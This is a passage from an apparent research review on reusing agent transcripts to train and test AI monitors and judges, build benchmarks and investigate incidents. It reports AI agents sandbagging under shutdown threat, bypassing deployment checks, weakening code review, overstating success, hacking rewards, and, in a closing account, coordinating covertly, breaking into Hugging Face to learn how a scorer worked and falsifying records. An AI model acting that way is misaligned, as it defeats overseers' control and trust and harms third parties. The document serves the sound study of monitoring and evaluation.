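Filtering reused transcripts can exclude hard or long ones. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, trained two small monitors called Gleipnir on 8,688 transcripts from five existing sources. They used a larger model, Kimi K3, to score every transcript and dropped the 852 whose scores didn't match the original label. This removes mislabelled transcripts, but also any that Kimi K3 scored wrongly, which are probably among the hardest. Their six test benchmarks left out transcripts over 28,000 tokens, which removed 650 of the 1,500 transcripts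 in one benchmark. The runs that Kapoor and colleagues published average about 115,000 tokens, so good results on these benchmarks may not hold for runs of that length.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar behaviour

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie would recognise others. The team built 12 settings that pushed chat models to lie. In one, a model plays a spokesperson and denies a fact it states correctly when asked neutrally. In another, the instructions threaten a model with shutdown if its chess rating gets too high, and it picks a worse move than it can find. The team then trained Gemma 3 models to detect whether a reply was a lie, using about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types.

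On the lie types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half of the lie types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without any training. Combining more datasets did not help. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt.

The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. For example, training on one kind of claimed inability helped with the chess lies, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Labelling problems may explain part of the failure to transfer, because a GPT-5 judge changed about 25% of the original labels. A detector can match doubtful labels within a setting by learning what that setting looks like, which would raise its score only on familiar lies. The data are chat replies, so the drop may be larger or smaller for agent transcripts.

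A small forum study, also not about agents, found a steeper drop for deception probes on five open models. When tested on the dataset they were trained on, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on role-play tended to score sandbagging answers as less deceptive than the others, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27. Reversing the scores would have made these probes useful, but a developer would need labels from the new dataset to know to do so. The role-play data were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format.

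Training can also transfer well. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 synthetic chats to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They asked the models whether agents in coding transcripts had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on the chats improved performance 75% as much as training on other agent transcripts did. Adding chats to a small set of agent transcripts helped even when the chats outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1, which is useful when positive examples are scarce.

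One possible reason for the better result is that harmful requests and dangerous agent actions share visible content, such as attack commands, whereas a bad chess move and a spokesperson's denial share little except the dishonesty. Neither study tests this explanation.

Martin and Roger also found two failures, both of which occurred because the model inferred its task from the training data instead of the prompt. In the first, which they call "overflowing", a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons requests and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In the second, "sticking", the trained model was asked whether the user was French and still answered yes for chats about cyberattacks, although it had answered correctly before the training.

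When someone reuses a monitor along with its transcripts, there is a particular risk that the monitor will keep answering its old question. Suppose a developer trains a monitor to find reward hacking on SWE-bench, then changes the prompt to ask whether the agent deleted a user's files. The monitor might go on flagging reward hacking. Testing it on new transcripts with the old question would not reveal this. The developer would need to ask the new question about familiar transcripts where the two questions have different answers.

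Training the model to follow general instructions afterwards largely fixed both failures, but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order of training matters. Martin and Roger found that 3,000 classification examples still had their full benefit after training on 200,000 instruction examples, but much of it disappeared when they shuffled the two sets together. Each classification example trains the model on a single token, compared with about 4,000 for the average instruction example, so the instruction examples dominate a mixed batch.

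### When accuracy rises but skill may not

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes that use a model's internal activity just before it acts to predict whether an agent's next step requires a tool. They trained the probes on Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset, then tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), another set of tool-use tasks, without retraining them or adjusting the threshold. For the model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was right on 75.3% of held-out Nemotron steps and 87.7% of BFCL steps.

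That looks like an improvement, but the mix of steps also changed. In the Nemotron test data, 52% of steps needed a tool. The BFCL share follows from the agent's own results. GPT-OSS missed 10.8% of the tool calls it needed to make, made needless calls on 56.3% of the other steps, and was right on 83.6% of steps overall. If $q$ is the share of steps that needed a tool, then

$$0.836=0.892q+0.437(1-q)$$

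and $q$ is about 0.88. Always predicting "tool" would therefore be right about as often as the probe. The same calculation for Gemma 3 27B gives the same share, and its probe, at 77.7%, did ten points worse than that rule.

The GPT-OSS probe may still have some skill on BFCL, because it could be missing some needed calls while correctly identifying some steps that need none. Its true and false positive rates on BFCL would show whether it does. On Nemotron they were 74% and 23%. If both rates had been the same on BFCL, the probe would have been right on only about 74% of steps, so at least one of them changed.

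A second probe, which sorted tool calls into low, medium and high risk, fell from 90.3% accuracy on Nemotron to 46.6% on BFCL. This drop is also hard to interpret. In the Nemotron test data, 89% of the calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been nearly as accurate. Tatsat and Shater also had to fit BFCL's tools into risk categories designed for Nemotron, so some of the new labels may be wrong. In one BFCL trading episode, the probe rated all five steps as high risk, including one that only looked up account information.

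### Good rankings with bad thresholds

A good AUROC on new data doesn't show that the old threshold still works, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change both the true and false positive rates at the old threshold.

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, positive scores follow one centred on 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5%.

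| Scores in the new setting | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.98 | 91% | 5% |
| All 1 point higher | 0.98 | 99% | 26% |
| All 1 point lower | 0.98 | 64% | 0.4% |

Scores could rise like this if the new agents do security work, where even honest runs contain suspicious commands.

Ferrao and Kumar measured how far thresholds drift. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the benign transcripts in their six benchmarks, which mostly test for sabotage and hidden side tasks. They then applied the monitors to 124 reward hacks and 1,823 legitimate runs by 15 other agent models on programming problems. They measured ranking with a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 20% and equals 1 for a perfect monitor.

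| Monitor | Partial AUROC | Reward hacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.652 | 53% | 6.0% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.673 | 28% | 1.1% |
| pplx-decider v1.3 | 0.597 | 17% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.610 | 7% | 0.2% |
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.283 | 2% | 0.2% |

The first four monitors ranked the runs about equally well, but the share of hacks they caught ranged from 7% to 53%. Some of Kimi's apparent advantage comes from its threshold, at which it flagged six times as many legitimate runs as intended. GPT-6 Luna flagged a fifth as many as intended, so it would probably have caught more hacks with a lower threshold.

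Resetting the threshold on benign runs from the new setting would correct these false positive rates, and Ferrao and Kumar recommend it. It would have made little difference for Gleipnir 27B, whose false positive rate was already close to 1%. The monitor had caught 87.4% of the harmful runs in the benchmarks at that rate, but it caught only 28% of the reward hacks. A developer cannot detect such a drop from benign transcripts alone and also needs positive examples from the new setting.

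One programming problem accounts for 69 of the 124 hacks. Gleipnir 27B ranked that problem's hacks above its legitimate runs with an AUROC of 0.858, but flagged only 3% of the hacks. In these hacks, the agents added the expected sample output to an already correct solution, so whether the runs count as cheating depends on intent. All 124 hacks come from five problems, and a different five could give very different percentages.

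Some operators need far lower false positive rates than these tests can measure. Ferrao and Kumar mention a classifier on production traffic that refuses 0.05% of requests. At that rate, their 1,823 legitimate runs would produce about one false alarm, too few to set a threshold by. *SWE-BENIGN* provides 4,000 harmless actions from real coding sessions for measuring false alarms. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could be up to about 0.075%, at 95% confidence.

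### Monitors that block actions

If a monitor only alerts a reviewer after a run, stored transcripts can show which runs it would have flagged. But if it blocks actions, the run could have gone differently from the transcript after the first block. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model approves or blocks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that most paid plans would use it by default. Ferrao and Kumar write that a blocked agent has to find another approach, and that after repeated blocks it stops and asks the user.

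Anthropic gives an example in which an agent's deployment command fails a check and the agent retries it with an option that skips the check. The monitor blocks the second attempt. In a stored transcript from a session without the monitor, the second command would have run. The agent might have responded to a block by fixing the fault, asking the user or giving up, but the transcript doesn't show which it would have done.

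Replaying a monitor over old transcripts can therefore estimate how often it would interrupt a run at least once, but not how often it would interrupt in total or how many tasks would still succeed. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarises Anthropic's tests, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. If that rate applied independently to each of $n$ reviewed actions, the chance of at least one false block would be

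$$1-(1-0.004)^n$$

or 55% for a run with 200 reviewed actions. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this figure. After a false block, the agent may try something that looks more suspicious and trigger another, or it may find an acceptable alternative at once. METR considers its prompted monitors useful where people have time to review some false positives, but an automatic block takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

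The same tests found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A blocking monitor also has less of the transcript to use, because it has to decide before the agent acts. A test on complete transcripts lets the monitor use later evidence, such as a final message in which the agent admits to hard-coding an answer. To test a monitor under the blocking condition, developers can cut each stored transcript just before the action in question. *SWE-BENIGN* supports such a test, since each item is a single action with a pointer to the session it came from. However, the agents in those sessions ran with permission checks turned off, so the data can't show how they would have reacted to a block.

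Old archives may also become less representative as blocking monitors spread. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, so earlier transcripts contain few refusals. Sessions under auto mode will probably contain more retries and fewer completed dangerous actions. An agent's behavior can change further if developers also train it against the monitor. After such training in *hacktrace*, Qwen stopped writing the comments that one monitor relied on.

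Measuring the effect of a blocking monitor requires new runs, ideally on the same tasks, with the monitor switched on in a randomly chosen half of the runs. An option that takes less compute is to restore the sandbox to its state just before a flagged action, block the action, and let the agent continue. This requires a saved copy of the sandbox, which a transcript doesn't include.

### Monitoring real coding sessions

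Transcripts of real use avoid some of these problems, because nobody staged the tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions. Some are Transluce's own, and the rest come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. The researchers wrote one rubric for weakening review or monitoring without permission and another for overstating success. They tried the rubrics on 100 random runs, corrected them by hand, and had Claude Opus 5 apply them. During refinement, they also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue the opposite case for every session the judge had rated severe, and they reviewed the disagreements.

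| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening review or monitoring | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Both sets of sessions come from real use and were read by the same judge, but the agents weakened review about 20 times as often in one as in the other. A rate measured in real use therefore still depends on where the sessions came from. The SWE-chat sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the paper warns that these early adopters may not be typical. Many sessions also didn't require review, so the agent had none to skip. One user, whose projects had explicit review rules, accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of weakened review. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%.

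About 79% of the SWE-chat sessions judged for weakened review used Claude Opus 4.6, so they would test a monitor mainly on that model's behavior. The researchers advise against comparing models with this data, because people used different models for different work.

The labels' definitions also limit their reuse. An agent that skips a check is labelled as weakening review even if it openly tells the user. The label for overstating success covers both careless and deliberate claims, so a developer would have to relabel those sessions before using them as examples of lying.

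The study does not report a false positive rate for the finished judge, and even a low rate would matter because so few sessions were severe. If the judge wrongly called 0.5% of the non-severe sessions severe, about 24 of the 95 severe cases of weakened review would be false positives. The judge probably also missed some severe cases. The researchers found it hard to detect omissions, such as an agent that never ran a required review but described its work as ready. Without the full codebase, they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered, and they called a case severe only when the transcript alone could prove it.

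## New benchmarks made from old transcripts

Researchers can also build new benchmarks from old runs. They can use past scores to choose which tasks to keep in a shorter benchmark, use annotated transcripts to test how well judges find errors, or have a new agent take over an old run partway through. All three designs depend on how the original agents behaved, and newer agents may behave differently.

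### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Running one agent on six of the benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues' archive costs about $720 at median prices. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested whether part of a benchmark would rank agents in the same order as the whole. Seven of the study's eight benchmarks came from that archive and had results for 13 to 38 agents each. The eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had results for 101. The agents used 33 scaffolds in all.

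Ndzomga's rule keeps the tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. It comes from item response theory, which models a test result as depending on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the information the result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is highest when $p$ is 50%, and close to zero when nearly all agents pass the task or nearly all fail it. The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks in seven of the benchmarks, and would save about $447 of the $720.

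Ndzomga tested the rule against other ways of choosing tasks by selecting tasks using some agents' results and making predictions for the other, held-out agents. The table lists the five versions of this test in order of how much the held-out agents could differ from those used to select tasks. The rank correlations compare each predicted order with the order on the full benchmark. $R^2$ measures how well the predicted scores match the real ones. It is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if the predictions are no better than using the average for every agent, and negative if they are worse.

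| Agents held out | Rank correlation, best method | Rank correlation, average | $R^2$, best method | $R^2$, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, within a scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| All agents in one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Each new agent, in order of submission | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

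The results in the "best method" columns are biased upward because they use whichever selection method did best on each benchmark. But the 30–70% rule also did well on its own, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 in the three versions that Ndzomga breaks down by benchmark. Those averages exclude SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fell in that range.

The low $R^2$ for a random fifth is surprising, since most of those agents use familiar scaffolds. But a fifth of 13 to 38 agents is only three to eight, and if their scores are close together, even small errors give a low $R^2$. The 0.54 may therefore be due more to the small number of test agents than to poor predictions.

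The high rank correlations also need to be compared with a baseline, because the short test's tasks also count toward the full score. On Terminal-Bench, the same number of randomly chosen tasks matched the rule on average, with a correlation of 0.98. The rule helped more on Online Mind2Web, where it averaged 0.92 and random choices averaged 0.81. The worst random set there had a correlation of only 0.54, which matters because an evaluator picking tasks at random would use only one set.

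### Why the order survives

Ndzomga suggests a simple explanation. Let $x$ be an agent's score on the kept tasks and $y$ its score on the full benchmark, with

$$y=\alpha x+\beta+\varepsilon$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, agents stay in the same order unless the leftover differences $\varepsilon$ are large enough to swap two of them. Predicting $y$ itself also requires the right $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which can change with the scaffold. For example, past agents might suggest $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=5$ points when the correct values for a new scaffold are 0.6 and 2.

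| Score on kept tasks | Predicted full score | Actual full score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 32% |
| 60% | 53% | 38% |

The predicted order is perfect, but $R^2$ is about −6.2. Ndzomga found a milder mismatch on Online Mind2Web, where holding out a whole scaffold gave a negative $R^2$ but a rank correlation above 0.90.

This explanation assumes that a new scaffold helps or hurts most models by similar amounts. The harness comparison by Li, Zhou and colleagues is a counterexample, since Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and lost to it in PI. A shorter test could still detect such a reversal, because the agents run the kept tasks in the new harness, but it would miss a reversal that came mainly from the dropped tasks. Ndzomga argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one. This offers little reassurance about agents of similar ability,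 which are often the ones people most want to compare. Even with the best selection methods, about 10% of pairs were ranked in the wrong order when a whole scaffold was held out.

Ndzomga also argues that a benchmark's grading errors distort rankings less than scores, because an error that affects all agents alike leaves their order intact, but grading errors don't always affect agents alike. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label the runs of several web agents. On the WebArena benchmark, the official grader passed Qwen2.5-VL on 29.5% of tasks and GPT-4o on 25.6%, while the experts passed Qwen on 33.3% and GPT-4o on 42.3%. The grader and the experts judged the same runs, so luck in the runs can't explain the reversal. A shorter test chosen to reproduce the official ranking would also reproduce this mistake. One of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks is τ-bench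 Airline, where half the tasks are faulty.

### How a shorter test ages

Tasks of medium difficulty get easier as agents improve. Suppose a new generation of models multiplies the odds of passing every task by eight.

| Old pass rate | New pass rate |
|---|---|
| 11% | 50% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 70% | 95% |

The kept tasks now have pass rates of 77% to 95%, and a task that 50% of earlier agents passed now provides only about 40% as much information as before. The rule dropped the tasks that are now most informative, which only 11% of earlier agents passed.

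Ndzomga found little sign that the task selection became outdated on Terminal-Bench, where 51 agents joined the original 50 over three and a half months. The rule's rank correlation was 0.975 when agents were tested in order of submission and 0.986 when one agent was held out at a time. But Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability could quickly make the selection outdated, and recommends running the full benchmark occasionally. A sudden rise in pass rates on the kept tasks suggests that a full run is due.

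The rule is also unsuitable for detecting a new dangerous capability, because that requires the tasks that every earlier agent failed.

### Choosing tasks by what agents did

A developer who has just changed an agent may care more about whether its pass rate has fallen than about its rank. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose tasks for this purpose in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, using both the scores and the text of 31,779 public transcripts. They group tasks by how many past runs passed them, convert each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and pick the tasks whose transcripts are closest to the average of their group. Their short test therefore consists of typical tasks, unlike Ndzomga's, which consists of the tasks that best separate agents.

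The table shows the typical error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points, when the short test has 10% of the tasks.

| How the tasks are chosen | Later runs with a new model or settings | Later runs with a new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| At random within groups with the same past results | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| By transcript content within those groups | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the past scores, which take much less storage and computation than transcripts. The transcripts help less when the scaffold changes, and with 30% of the tasks they slightly increased the average error. Ayyad and colleagues had expected a change of scaffold to be the hardest case, because old transcripts may not reflect how an agent behaves in a new scaffold.

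The transcripts help more with unlucky draws. In the worst 5% of draws, choosing at random within the groups can produce an error of 15 or 16 points on some later run, while the largest error with the transcript method was about 9 points. Even so, a 10% test is better at detecting a collapse than a drop of two or three points, unless its errors for the old and new versions happen to cancel out.

Ayyad and colleagues first had to remove phrases such as "tests passed", which reveal the result, and some tool names, which reveal the code repository. A simple classifier could still predict whether a run had passed, and in the new-model data its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.2% after the cleaning. They attribute this to words that describe the task, so the method may still be grouping transcripts partly by task and not only by how the agent worked.

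### Annotated transcripts as a test for judges

Researchers also build benchmarks that test the judge instead of the agent. People label a set of transcripts, and a judge's score is how well it reproduces their labels.

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) on tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it had unintended side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. Two people labelled a subset of the runs and agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 LLM judges tested had a precision above 70% in identifying successful runs.

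The best judge had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes. Its precision would change for newer agents even if it stayed equally good at judging. If 30% of the runs succeeded, it wrongly passed about 15% of the failures. With the same rates of recognising successes and wrongly passing failures, its precision would be 93% for a newer agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

The rates could also get worse. Lù and colleagues found that judges tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed the run. A newer agent whose mistaken reports are more convincing could lead the judge to pass more failed runs, and the old transcripts wouldn't show this.

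*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on a harder task, finding every error in a transcript and identifying its type. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors in the benchmark's 148 transcripts. The agents run on o3-mini in the transcripts from GAIA, a set of research questions, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a different scaffold, in those from SWE-bench. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA transcripts and 5% on the SWE-bench ones, where an error counted only if the judge got both its location and its type right.

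The model, scaffold and tasks all differ between the two sets. The SWE-bench transcripts are also about twice as long, and judges generally did worse on longer transcripts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that coding errors are harder to find.

The errors also depend partly on the set-up. To get more of them, Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on how much output it could print. In one transcript, an annotator marked an error because the agent broke a 500-character limit. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors in TRAIL. If newer agents rarely make such mistakes, a judge's total score is a poor measure of how well it would find the mistakes they do make. Its scores for each kind of error are more useful, though some kinds have very few examples.

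*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reuses TRAIL to develop judges. It splits TRAIL's 117 GAIA transcripts into one half for development and another for testing. Both halves come from the same model and scaffold, so the test doesn't show whether the judges would work on another agent's errors.

### Finding the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ask judges to name the step that caused a failure, defined as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs by teams of agents on GAIA and another set of web research tasks. Most of the teams were assembled by an algorithm and ran on GPT-4o. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the runs to label these steps, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The paper's best method identified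 the right step in 14.2% of runs.

A judge can get a score like that without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculate that a judge that always named the first step would be right 15.9% of the time for the algorithm-built teams. Some later systems score up to 51.6% on the same runs, so better judges do get useful information from the text.

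Naagarajan and Streif also looked at failures in τ-bench's customer-service tasks. In one set, always naming the last step as the decisive one matched the label 96% of the time, because most of these agents had given up and by convention the label goes on the point where they did so. To find steps that were actually decisive, the researchers replayed each run and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B contained a step that put the goal out of reach.

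How often such a step exists depends on the agent. In a smaller set of airline failures, 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's 34 failures had one, and none of Mistral-24B's 30 did. A judge that is good at finding one agent's fatal mistakes may therefore have none to find in another agent's failures.

Designers can get more certain labels by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error at one step of successful runs, letting the agent continue, and keeping the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the method leaves traces that can reveal where the error was inserted. In 310 of 311 runs by one of the systems, the inserted error is the last step with written reasoning, because the steps after the agent restarts have none. Always picking the last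 step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 reading the transcripts.

Xu and Gao then trained small judges on these labels, and the judges scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. The trained judges had mostly looked for where the reasoning stopped, but anyone choosing a judge by its original score would have picked one of them.

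The mix of inserted and natural errors can also change which judge scores higher. On AFTraj, a benchmark which contains both kinds, a classifier that reads only one turn at a time ties with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%.

| | Inserted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) |
|---|---|---|
| One-turn classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

New agents in ordinary use will make only natural errors, and GPT-4.1 is the much better choice for those here. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures are inserted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of task.

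### Restarting from another agent's history

Evaluators can also restart an old run to test a new agent. They repeat the old agent's commands to restore the sandbox, give the new agent the earlier messages as if they were its own, and let it continue. Evaluators then don't have to run each new agent through the early steps, and every agent starts from the same situation.

The new agent might never have reached that situation by itself. If it would choose the same action as the old agent 90% of the time, its chance of repeating 20 steps exactly is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, and its chance of repeating 50 is 0.5%. These figures overstate the problem, because different actions can lead to similar situations, but the difference between the old history and what the new agent would have done still tends to grow as the history gets longer.

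Let $h$ be a history up to the restart, and $s(h)$ the new agent's chance of succeeding from there. Then

$$\text{restart score}=\sum_h p_{\text{old}}(h)\,s(h),\qquad \text{ordinary score}=\sum_h p_{\text{new}}(h)\,s(h)$$

Suppose the old agent follows a false lead in 60% of runs and the new one would in only 10%. The new agent succeeds 30% of the time after a false lead and 80% otherwise. Its restart score is $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.8=50\%$, but its ordinary score would be $0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.8=75\%$. Reweighting the histories could in principle correct this, but only if the old runs include the histories that the new agent would produce.

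The old transcript can also change how the new agent behaves. The agent may see reasoning written in another model's style, or no reasoning if the provider hid it. If the old agent had already started to cheat, the new one may continue what looks like its own plan. Such a test would measure whether an agent continues cheating, not whether it would start.

Few studies measure these effects directly on agent tests, but research on training shows that continuing someone else's work and starting from scratch are partly separate skills. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a model practised hard problems only by continuing partial solutions that it would have been very unlikely to write itself. Its accuracy improved first when it was given partial solutions about as long as those in training, and only later when it started from scratch. When the partial solutions in training were very long, the improvement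 took longer to spread.

*From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) studies agents that learn by continuing from the early steps of a teacher's runs. In the comparison with the largest gap, agents trained only on their continuations scored 78.79, while agents also trained on the teacher's opening steps scored 96.00. Starting from a good position evidently didn't teach the agents everything they could learn from the opening steps.

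Restarting is still useful when an agent cannot start a run unaided. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses it to test base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Each base model continues from the same short opening, written by a model trained to follow instructions. This gives a fair comparison of how well base models continue that opening, though a model similar to the one that wrote it could have an advantage. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the test with openings from other models. They can also restart the original agent from its own history to see how much restarting changes the result.

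Conclusions drawn from old histories are more reliable when the question is about the environment. For example, Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check whether the goal was still reachable, which doesn't depend on which agent would have continued.

### Answers in published transcripts

A published transcript can give later models the answers to a test. A successful SWE-bench transcript contains a patch that passes the hidden tests, and even a failed transcript can contain the task and much of the relevant code. METR held back part of MALT for this reason. Transcripts of cheating, such as those in Terminal Wrench, can also reveal how to cheat.

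An agent with web access can also look for answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues inspected their logs and found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

Leaked answers distort scores more on a shorter benchmark. Ndzomga's rule cuts one 50-task benchmark to 21 tasks, so a single leaked answer can add 4.8 percentage points to a score instead of 2. The rule can also make leaked tasks more likely to be kept. If half of the past agents passed a hard task because they had seen the answer and the other half failed it, the rule would keep the task because its pass rate was 50%, even though passing depended on having seen the answer rather than on ability.

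Benchmarks for judges have the same weakness, since both the transcripts and the labels are public. TRAIL and Who&When have been available since 2025, so a newer model that scores well on them may have seen the labels in training. New transcripts with new labels would test this and also show how the judge handles newer agents' errors. For restarted runs, evaluators also need to check that the borrowed opening doesn't contain the solution, as the researchers did for the base models.

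Evaluators can estimate the size of a leak by publishing transcripts for only a random half of their tasks. Suppose later models improve by 20 percentage points on the half with published transcripts and by 12 on the other half. The extra 8 points are an estimate of how much the published transcripts raised scores.

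## Transcripts as evidence in incident investigations

A few damaged logs hardly change a pass rate, but an investigator may have to rely on a single log entry to establish what an agent did at a particular time. Investigators therefore need to know whether any runs or parts of runs are missing, whether the entries are true, and when each action took place. They also need the chain of custody, a history of who has held the files and could have changed them. An AI agent under investigation may also have been able to alter its own record.

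### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

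OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

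Many of these agents had impossible tasks, since an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get around.

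### How the evidence widened

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. METR could check for missed agents because the message board was a separate record, and every message on it should match an action in some agent's transcript.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to identify their writers. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators identified the writers of only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI identified six, so failing to trace a message did not prove that its transcript was missing. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for missed matches, this suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of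 the activity.

For the last visit, OpenAI searched for the message board's address instead. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR tried to trace another 100 messages. It matched 93 to the exact action and six only to an agent, and could not place the remaining one.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 285; the full message board only on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
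| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts | How agents reasoned about the rules, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote and read which messages, how the large projects developed, and that agents had falsified records |

The extra transcripts also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project, as METR had thought. The name usually belonged to a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

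METR estimates that the agents in its final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that their transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts end early, and others are missing activity because an agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. One agent noticed messages from itself that it did not remember sending. In a sample of 100, 93 were exact matches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. AI agents did the tracing and were told to keep trying after a failure, which could also have produced some false matches.

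The estimate covers only the main message board. Agents had set up another board five hours earlier, and some shared files through outside services. Tracing messages also cannot reveal a missing agent that read the board but never wrote on it.

### Missing times and falsified entries

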